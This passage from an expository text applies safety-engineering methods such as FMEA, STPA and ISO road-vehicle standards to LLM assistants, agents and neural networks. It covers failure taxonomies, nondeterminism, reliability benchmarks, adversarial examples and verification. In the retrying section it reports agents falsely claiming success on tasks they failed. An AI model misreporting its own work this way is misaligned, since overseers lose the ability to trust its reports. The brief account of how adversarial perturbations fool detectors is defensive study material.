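Pan and colleagues briefly describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the result is a wrong action although no component seems to have failed. Suppose this happens at the plant with the reactor, which has recently replaced its vessel with one that has a lower pressure limit. The row could look like this:

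| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Give technicians the procedure now in force |
| Failure mode | Presents a withdrawn procedure as current |
| Causes | The archive still holds the old revision; the search ranks documents by their wording and ignores their status |
| Effect | The technician sets the relief valve for the old vessel; the new one can burst |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | Unknown |
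| Detection | 9, because the citation leads to a real document that supports the answer |
| Countermeasures | Remove withdrawn procedures from the archive; check each cited revision against the register of current ones; display the revision and its date |

The search found a document on the right subject, the model summarised it accurately, and the technician followed an official procedure. Each could pass a separate test, as could the two modules of the Mars Climate Orbiter. A team that examined the parts one by one would probably never write this row, so the team also has to list the function of the whole assistant.

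Generic signals would not help much either. For invented content, Pan and colleagues suggest watching for missing citations and contradictions with the source, but this answer cites a source and agrees with it. The failure fits best under the operating loop, where they list skipped validation.

The countermeasures follow the same order of preference as the reactor's. Clearing out the archive removes the hazard. The check against the register is a barrier that needs only a few lines of conventional code, while displaying the date works only if a technician notices it. None of them requires knowing how the language model works. They are simple because "withdrawn" has an exact meaning and the plant keeps a register that shows whether it applies.

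### Rows that name an open class

Pan and colleagues also have a row for "unsupported generation", which is output that has no basis in the sources. One example is Deloitte Australia's report for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. The same row would also cover minor errors, such as a wrong birthday in a greeting card.

Cases of unsupported generation have only the description of the output in common, so a team can't sensibly give them one severity score. It also can't mark that row of the analysis as resolved, because a control that catches invented references may let invented quotations through. "Valve stuck shut" is also a broad class, but every case involves a valve that doesn't move, and an engineer can show on a test bench that a cleaned valve moves again.

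In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found that machine learning has faults of its own, for example in the training set or the learning algorithm, but no failure modes of its own. These faults can only raise the error rate, which results in an incorrect output for some input, as with most software failures. Salay et al. concluded that the existing rules for failure analysis apply unchanged.

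The argument is sound but of little practical use to an FMEA team. "Incorrect output" covers every failure of almost any program, but it is too broad to design a countermeasure against. The team has to divide it into failure modes narrow enough to act on, such as "misses pedestrians in dark clothing at night", and needs a basis for choosing them.

### Lists from observation and lists from judgement

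In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) started from observed failures in systems where several language-model agents share a task. With six expert annotators, they examined 150 traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Typical entries are "step repetition" and "fail to ask for clarification".

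Three annotators then applied the definitions and reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such a high figure means that different people can apply the definitions consistently. It can't show that the list is complete, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim that it is.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes, based on the research literature and professional judgement, with five each for reasoning, for input and context, and for operation. The paper reports no annotation study, so we don't know whether two readers would classify the same failure the same way. The list includes problems that benchmark runs are unlikely to reveal, such as "cost-driven degradation", where a company saves money by switching to a weaker model or shortening the input, and the answers get worse without any alert.

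At least six of Vinay's modes have labels taken from Cemri and colleagues, including "step repetition" and "task derailment". Because much of the overlap between the two lists is copied, it can't be used to check completeness the way the overlap between two separate hospital teams' lists can.

Newer work suggests that each kind of system needs its own list. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Three of the 14 modes can't occur there because they require a shared process. Other failures are new, such as "undiscovered capability". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three failures of agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. Two fitted the older list well, but the third, in which the agents' estimates settled on a midpoint, had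 no clean match.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built their taxonomy from a much larger sample of 3,211 failed runs in which agents debated over several rounds. Many failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers, when a group settled too early or dropped a correct minority view. Isolated mistakes in the first round were not the main problem. An analyst who tested each agent alone would have missed the failures that emerged later. For a team with a new product, a published taxonomy is a good set of prompts, much like the guide words, but the team will have to find the remaining failure modes in its own logs.

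### Scores without a count, from a judge that errs

The reactor's engineers can give a pump a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 because many similar pumps have run for many years. The occurrence score for the withdrawn procedure has no such basis. Ten reports from technicians could come from a thousand answers or from a million, which would change the rate by a factor of a thousand. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to identify types of causes. They could calculate rates for self-driving cars because testers had recorded the miles driven, but they know of no field records that count task-hours or tool calls for agents.

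Even a good count goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want engineers to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or policy changes, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends the same for any agent that receives a software update. If a supplier replaces the model every month, the plant has only a month of use to estimate each failure rate, far too little for rare failures.

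Detection scores have a different weakness, which is that they often depend on a language model that misses some failures. Developers can't read every answer an assistant gives, so they use a second model as a judge. Cemri and colleagues used one to label 1,642 traces. Measured against human labels, it reached a kappa of 0.77 and found 77 per cent of the failures, so a judge of that quality would miss about 23 of every 100 bad answers.

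Judges also disagree with one another. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, three additional judge models received the same final answers, correct solutions and definitions of failure but still differed on which failure had occurred.

The two problems can reinforce each other. If the judge tends to overlook a certain failure, few cases appear in the logs, and the team gives that failure a low occurrence score. The team may also believe that the judge catches nearly everything, and so give the failure a low detection score. The risk priority number is then low for the failure that most needs attention. The AI-FMEA summary omits the scores, which seems the better choice until a team has usage counts and has tested its judge on its own data.

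### What practitioners gained and missed

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Each person heard a five-minute introduction to FMEA and another to STPA, the method that starts from unacceptable losses, and then discussed how the methods might apply to a system they knew.

They strongly agreed that the methods would bring structure to work that had often depended on brainstorming and on who was in the room. They had more trouble with the individual steps. FMEA gave them no systematic way to consider how people would use a product, and they doubted they could list all the product's failure modes. One scientist could not say whether a future risk was 10 or 90 per cent likely. Several asked how either method could work for a system with no defined application, such as a large language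 model.

Many also expected resistance inside their companies, where product teams are recognized for launches. One product manager thought a company would need "to hire an entirely new type of person". These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, so they are better evidence about the obstacles to using these methods than about the results the methods produce.

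*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on a product that generates images from text. The trial drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who build or evaluate such models. The lead author then applied both methods to the preparation of training data, the assembly of the product and its use by an artist. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes for the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions.

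The less obvious entries included a filter that was meant to remove non-English text but might also delete new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The finished model would then be unable to draw what those words describe. STPA added failures between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements too late for anyone to build the filter.

The analysts found all this without details of the model, which is good evidence that the methods work on the processes and components around a model. They did not analyse the model's architecture, because it was hard to divide into parts. Unlike the hospital researchers who studied antibiotic infusions, they had no incident records to compare their lists with, so they used published research, which can confirm only the failures that other people have already thought of.

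### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, requires failure analyses such as FMEA. When Salay and colleagues examined the standard in 2017, it made no provision for machine learning. It assumed that engineers specify each component's behaviour completely and check every refinement against that specification, but a training set is too incomplete to serve as one.

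They doubted that anyone could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, and suggested partial ones instead, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. They also reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual software units and found that about 40 per cent did not apply to machine learning at all. For example, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a neural network. Testing at boundary values still applies, because it doesn't require looking inside the network.

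They advised stating the purpose of each technique rather than its details, and using machine learning only within single components. If one network did everything from camera to steering, the vehicle's software would have no stable parts to analyse, because retraining on slightly different data could change the network's internal structure. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) later adapted the software part of the standard requirement by requirement.

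In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers "output insufficiencies" as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, so a detector that runs exactly as built and still misses a pedestrian falls within its scope. The abstract of ISO's draft lists safety requirements, data quality, architecture, testing and the evidence for a safety argument.

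ISO decided on 10 February 2026 to revise the document, and on 16 March it dropped a proposal for a separate second part on general requirements. The 2024 edition, which is still the published one, concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. Schmitt and colleagues, who wrote while that edition was in preparation, complained that it and related standards require rigour without prescribing techniques, and they offered their eleven-step table to fill that gap.

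## Does it matter that the same input can give different outputs?

A technician who asks the plant's maintenance assistant the same question twice may get the current procedure the first time and the withdrawn one the second. Engineers call this *nondeterminism*. It makes failures harder to find and fix, because a single test can't show whether a failure is present or whether a repair has removed it. The methods still work if the failure rate is stable, as with the steel axle.

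### Where the variation comes from

Little of the variation comes from the trained model. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, which the software combines with the input by multiplication and addition. If the software does this arithmetic in the same order on the same hardware, the pedestrian detector gives the same output for the same picture every time.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software around it then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can switch this sampling off by setting a value called the *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Users of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often don't have this setting.

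Outputs can vary even at temperature zero because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding two fours to 1,000 one at a time leaves 1,000. Adding the fours together first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that the same input can give different outputs mainly because servers process several users' requests together. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums, so the answer one person gets can depend on how many other people are using the server. A common earlier explanation was that a graphics processor does many sums at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. Horace He showed in the paper that this is wrong for language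 models. When he repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical.

The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from that token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", which the same model may complete with "eggs" or "butter".

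Other variation comes from changes in the system or its surroundings. A web page may have changed, or the supplier may have replaced the model. Engineers can track such changes by recording versions, as they do for ordinary software, and they should also record the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that results at temperature zero differed across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Storing numbers with more digits reduced the differences considerably.

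### Making a language model repeatable

To remedy this, He rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch. He tested the change by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With standard software, the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the new arithmetic, all 1,000 texts were identical.

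Making the output repeatable slows the software down. A smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after He improved one component. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a program for running language models, now offers repeatable output based on the same work.

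Repeatability helps an engineer study a failure, but it doesn't make the answer correct. It can also hide a near miss, because anyone testing the repeatable version would see only one birthplace and wouldn't know that a slightly different question might produce the other. *Stochastic CHAOS* opposes deterministic inference altogether, arguing that variability is essential to how these models work.

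### Ordinary programs vary too

Suppose a bank account holds 100 dollars and two programs each withdraw 30. If both read the balance before either writes a new one, both write 70, and the bank loses 30 dollars. If one program finishes before the other starts, the balance is correctly 40. Programmers call this a *race condition*, and it can occur in software that uses no machine learning.

In 1985 Jim Gray, a computer scientist at the manufacturer Tandem, distinguished *Bohrbugs*, which recur whenever a program repeats the operation, from *Heisenbugs*, which usually disappear on a second try. He examined error logs from several dozen systems that ran a program for managing print queues. When one copy of the program detected a fault, it stopped, and a backup copy tried the operation again. The second attempt failed for only one of 132 faults. Gray attributed this to testing, which he said removes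 most of the bugs that always recur and leaves rare ones that depend on timing or unusual hardware conditions.

Engineers were therefore familiar with nondeterminism long before language models, and already had a good remedy for it. Whether that remedy works for learned systems depends on how many of their failures go away on a second try.

### From a failure state to a failure probability

A given configuration of a nondeterministic system fails with some probability, rather than always or never, so its row in the failure table must give that probability instead of just "fails". FMEA already has an occurrence column for this, and fault trees already work with probabilities.

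Checking a repair takes more work, however. Suppose the assistant cites the withdrawn procedure one time in five. After a repair, ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence that it worked, because an unrepaired assistant would do the same about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). Fourteen correct answers in a row are needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how much an agent's results vary with a score they call *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the score:

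1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)^2

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has a *p* of 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)^2 = 0.36. Three successes out of five give 0.04. Five successes and five failures both give 1, because the score measures repeatability, not quality. With five runs, the score also slightly overstates an erratic agent's consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

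Another measure is the chance of succeeding several times in a row. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task has about a 43 per cent chance of eight successes in a row, if the runs are independent (0.9^8). An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the rest has the same average, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90 per cent of the tasks. Safety engineers would much prefer the second agent, because they can list the tasks it fails and keep it away from them.

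Real agents fall between the two. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of tests in which agents operate a desktop computer. The agent solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once, but only about 36 per cent all ten times.

### Fifteen models on repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers kept 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

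Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. The researchers then made the conditions harder in several ways:

- They had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user.
- They changed field names and date formats in the tools.
- They injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 per cent of tool calls.

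They also asked the agents after each task how confident they were, and had a language model look for rule violations, such as skipping a customer's identity check.

Newer models were better *calibrated*, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency remained low and improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models also made little progress at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right. They improved at this on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

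Most agents coped well with the injected faults. That result is weaker than it looks, because the published pseudocode retries each faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. At the probabilities given there, only about 2 per cent of calls would have failed. Rewording the task did more harm, sharply lowering the accuracy of several models on GAIA. Repeatable arithmetic would therefore not solve the problem on its own, since users rarely word a question the same way twice.

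The consistency result also needs care, because a model that improves from no successes in five runs to three has become more useful, but its score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. A flat consistency score can therefore hide real progress on hard tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two benchmarks with one agent program for each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and chose measures that others might reasonably define differently. They add that temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

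Newer models' results still vary from run to run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Across five agents, the first run passed in 180 cases, and in 68 of those at least one later run failed. For Claude Fable 5.1, this happened in 21 of 43 cases.

### Retrying and voting

Gray's remedy was to try again. Developers can do this with an agent if they have a checker that separates good results from bad ones. Otherwise, they can run the agent several times and take the majority answer. The table shows the chance of getting a correct result from five independent runs with each method, assuming that the checker is perfect and that a majority means at least three correct answers.

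| Success rate of one run | Five attempts with a perfect checker | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 94% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting makes the agent's usual result more likely, so it helps on tasks the agent mostly gets right and hurts on tasks it mostly gets wrong. Neither method helps with a failure that happens on every run, and switching to another model helps only if that model fails on different inputs.

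Perfect checkers are also rare. Gray's print program stopped when it detected a fault, whereas agents often report success after failing. Sediqin and colleagues compared agents' final messages with a fresh grading of 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and confirmed false claims of success on 17 to 55 of them, depending on the model. Some actions also can't be retried. If a technician has already set the relief valve using the withdrawn procedure, a better answer may come too late.

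Some failures that look random come from unclear instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured the share of OSWorld tasks that an agent solved three times out of three. With GPT-5, clearer instructions raised the share from 45 to 58 per cent, and it reached 56 per cent with up to five retries and no explanation of what had gone wrong. The two remedies worked about equally well with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but retries helped far more than clearer instructions with Kimi 2.5. Retries with feedback on the mistake worked best for all three models.

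### How much of the difficulty is nondeterminism?

One way to find out is to count how many failures recur. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. It passed 12 tasks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 63 never. About 351 of the 435 runs did not pass, and 315 of those, or about 90 per cent, were on the 63 tasks where retrying had not helped. This is almost the reverse of what Gray found in his logs.

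That figure is probably somewhat too high, because an agent that has a one-in-ten chance of passing a task will still fail it five times in a row in 59 per cent of cases. The figure is also uncertain, because when the researchers repeated 50 of the tasks, the results varied on 23, whereas the earlier runs suggested about 13.

The share also depends on the tasks. The GPT-5 agent failed all ten attempts at about 22 per cent of the OSWorld tasks, and in a separate set of runs it failed about 42 per cent of the time. If the two sets of runs are comparable, roughly half its failures were on tasks it never solved. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) separated variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. On GAIA, variation between runs made up between 23 and 70 per cent of the total, depending on the model.

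Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried removing the randomness, by setting the temperature to zero and using arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5 to 18 per cent for one model and from 15 to 20.5 per cent for another, but fell from 22 to 17 per cent for a third. None became fully reliable, and some variation remained, presumably because the desktop did not behave identically each time. Nondeterminism is therefore only part of the difficulty. It requires more testing and makes failure rates more important, but even if outputs were repeatable, engineers would still have to find the inputs on which a system fails every time.

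## How can tests or proofs cover inputs without limit?

Nobody can test a learned system on every input, so engineers start by ruling most of them out. A self-driving truck that operates only on freeways should never encounter a roundabout, so its makers don't have to test it on one. But a camera on a freeway can still produce far more images than anyone could test.

### Dividing the operating envelope into scenarios

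In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich (2025) uses such a lorry to explain the traditional next step. Engineers state the operating envelope, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. They then divide it into *scenarios*, such as a car cutting in front of the lorry from the left. For each scenario they list the possible accidents, decide how much risk is acceptable and choose countermeasures. In Dietterich's example the acceptable risk is one death in 100 million hours, and the countermeasures include keeping a minimum distance and slowing down when another vehicle overtakes. These lead to requirements for the cameras, brakes and steering.

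Engineers can group inputs into scenarios, much as they group failure states into failure modes. They can then name a scenario, collect data for it and count the failures in it without listing every picture it covers.

Machine-learning developers usually work differently. Dietterich objects that they gather as much data as they can, often from sources that collected it for another purpose, with no guarantee that it covers the operating envelope well. Suppose that 1 per cent of a lorry's test pictures show fog, and that its detector finds 99.9 per cent of cars in clear weather but only half of them in fog. Its average score is 99.4 per cent. If the company then sends the lorry to a coast where half the days are foggy, the same detector's score drops to about 75 per cent.

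The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their training discounts rare events in this way. They recommend measuring the error rate separately for each scenario, demanding lower rates where a mistake would do more harm, and having a separate team collect the test data. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and then comparing them, much as the hospital researchers compared failure lists.

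Separate limits can also avoid needless restrictions. *When and How Severely* (2026) finds that, for a learned driving model with noisy sensors, a single noise limit for all driving was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. It proposes passing a scenario only if the noise stays below that scenario's limit and severe failures do not exceed a fixed maximum.

### The scenarios nobody has thought of

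The car industry's standard for this work is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, while the older ISO 26262 deals with faults. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway. The *triggering condition* is the set of circumstances that exposes the detector's limited accuracy and leads to the mistake. ISO says such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

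The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. According to the software company itemis, the aim is to shrink both hazardous areas, known and unknown. Once engineers know that a certain sign on a certain kind of bend triggers the brakes, they can handle it like a row in a failure table, for example by adding a second type of sensor or restricting where the function works.

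Manufacturers can't list an unknown hazardous scenario in a table or stage it on a test track, and most hours of ordinary driving will only repeat situations they already know. ISO 21448 still requires them to show that the remaining risk from these scenarios is acceptable, according to the summary of the standard in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). They must therefore make a claim about how often these scenarios will occur without knowing what they are. They must also keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

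Conventional systems have unknown hazards too, as the loss of the Milstar satellite showed. A public road adds many more because it is what the National Academies call an *open world*, where new objects appear even within the stated operating conditions. One of Dietterich's examples is the Onewheel, a motorised board that balances on a single tyre. A detector trained before the Onewheel existed has no training examples of a person moving at that height and speed.

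It would help if the system could at least recognise new kinds of input. Dietterich describes an experiment in which a network learned to classify six kinds of picture and was then shown four other kinds. Most of the unfamiliar pictures ended up near the centre of the network's internal map, away from the known groups, but others landed among those groups, where no alarm based on the map could single them out. This happens because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Training on much broader data has improved detection considerably, but Dietterich says no method can guarantee that it will detect every new kind of input.

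The edge of the envelope causes similar trouble. A lorry can use a satellite receiver to detect reliably enough that it has left the freeway, but it may need another learned component to detect fog, and that component will sometimes miss the fog. Some systems have no edge. In ISO's table of automation levels, a fully automated car (Level 5) has an unlimited domain, and Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that general-purpose AI has no defined domain outside narrow applications.

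### Counting what the tests have exercised

Even within one scenario, engineers need some way to decide when they have tested enough. For ordinary safety-critical code they measure *coverage*, the share of the program that the tests have exercised. Take an alarm that should sound if the pressure is high and the valve is shut. Branch coverage requires one test in which the alarm sounds and one in which it doesn't. A stricter measure, which aviation authorities expect for the most critical flight software, requires tests showing that each condition matters by itself:

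| Pressure high? | Valve shut? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second and third tests would both reveal it.

Engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage because, as Boiten noted, the whole network takes part in every calculation. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues therefore proposed *neuron coverage*. A neuron is one small calculation in a network, and it counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold. Ten random test inputs ran all the code of the networks they examined but activated at most about a third of the neurons. They then searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. They found thousands of errors, including one in which a self-driving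 system would have steered into a guard rail.

Those errors were real, but they didn't show that the neuron count had helped, because the search also targeted disagreements. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the count itself in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a reward for higher neuron coverage to existing methods of generating difficult inputs. The resulting inputs exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to give a narrower range of answers.

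A network with two inputs and two neurons shows how little the count can mean:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Suppose that a positive *y* means "pedestrian" and that every input shows one. For x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 0.2, so both neurons are active and *y* is 0.1. The network passes this test, which achieves full neuron coverage on its own. For x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.3, the same two neurons are active, but *y* is −0.3 and the network misses the pedestrian. A branch in a program usually separates cases that a programmer meant to treat differently. Nobody assigned such a meaning to a neuron, so activating it in one test doesn't establish how the network will behave on the next input.

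Safety engineers now look for coverage mainly outside the network. The National Academies want test data to cover each scenario and its "dimensions of variability", such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles. Testers can then test every combination of a few of these dimensions, as Kuhn and colleagues did with software settings. The Academies also recommend changing things that should make no difference, such as the background. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on the snow behind the bears, which a picture of a bear on grass would reveal.

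Testers can also use a program to search for versions of a scenario in which the system fails. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a simulator that starts from a recorded drive and alters the paths of other vehicles, within limits on their acceleration and steering, to make the automated car perform as badly as possible. This increased collisions by 376 per cent. After the developers retrained the system with the new cases, it still crashed in 17.7 per cent of the altered drives. Because the program chose these drives for their difficulty, the figures don't give the crash rate in normal traffic. The search is practical because it varies the movements of a few vehicles instead of 150,000 colour values, but its results are only as good as the simulated pictures.

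### Why a nearly identical picture can get a different answer

All this testing rests on the assumption that inputs close to a tested one will get similar answers. The National Academies say explicitly that safety depends on the system behaving smoothly between its training examples. *Adversarial examples* show that it often doesn't. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give the wrong answer.

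A rough calculation shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of its 150,528 colour values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by one level out of 255 is invisible. If the changes are random, most of their effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 4. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one, so that all the effects add up and the score moves by 1,505. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the input they often behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work.

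*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between programs that check neural networks. One set of problems uses three networks that recognise traffic signs, two of which identified more than 95 per cent of the signs in a German test set. Each network is tested on three pictures, and each picture may be changed by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels, which makes 45 cases. In 36 of them, the winning program found a change that made the network give an answer other than the required one. No program could prove any of the other nine safe.

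Attackers don't need access to the picture file, since researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. Defences have improved, but according to the National Academies, the best models on a well-established benchmark still classified little more than 70 per cent of pictures correctly under attack.

The danger is smaller than these results suggest for a car that nobody is attacking, because rain and sensor noise resemble the random changes in the calculation rather than the worst possible change. Still, a correct answer on one picture doesn't guarantee correct answers on similar pictures, so testers who want certainty about all of them need a method other than testing.

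### Proving an answer for a whole neighbourhood

A mathematical proof can cover all the neighbours at once. Researchers most often try to prove *local robustness*, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The distance, written ε, usually limits how far each value may move. For a picture, ε might be two colour levels, so the claim covers every picture in which no colour value differs from the original by more than two.

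Suppose, for example, that the small network's inputs x1 and x2 are both 0.5 and ε is 0.1, so that each can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network is locally robust there if *y* is positive for all those inputs. There are infinitely many of them, so testing can't settle the question.

The simplest method carries lower and upper limits through the network:

- x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
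- x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2.
- The lowest possible *y* is therefore at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1.

This is true but useless, because *y* could be positive or negative. The method is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, and no single input produces both. h1 is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, and h2 is highest when x1 is 0.6 and x2 is 0.4.

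Splitting the problem in two removes the pessimism. If x1 is no larger than x2, then h2 is zero and *y* equals h1, which is at least 0.3. If x1 is larger than x2, then h2 is simply x1 − x2, and the formula becomes:

y = (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 2(x1 − x2) = 3·x2 − x1 − 0.5

It is lowest when x2 is smallest and x1 is largest, which gives 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. In both cases *y* is at least 0.1, so the network outputs "pedestrian" for every input in the square. The proof does not cover x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.3, where the network fails, because that point is outside the square.

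The leading programs work in much the same way, but with far tighter bounds. They calculate bounds, split a neuron into its "zero" and "active" cases where the bounds are too loose, and repeat. Splitting takes a lot of computation, since a network with 300 undecided neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. In practice, many neurons don't need a split because the bounds already determine which case applies. In the small network, h1 never needed one because x1 + x2 − 0.5 is positive throughout the square.

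### From hundreds of neurons to 138 million parameters

Katz, Barrett and colleagues made the approach well known in 2017 with *Reluplex*, a program they tried on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the system's 45 networks has 300 neurons and maps five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, to one of five pieces of advice. One required property was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

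Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from the very common max(0, …) neurons. This puts it in a large family of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. In one set of networks from the competition, each network encodes a logic puzzle from the same family, called 3-SAT. The network can produce a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could quickly check every network could quickly solve every such puzzle.

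Some researchers had gone further and calculated how slow exact verification must be, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Those calculations are therefore unsupported, but the NP-completeness result did not rely on the hypothesis and still stands.

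The practical tools have kept improving despite the worst cases. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The competition has also grown. Its main track had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 13 programs and 24 sets in 2026.

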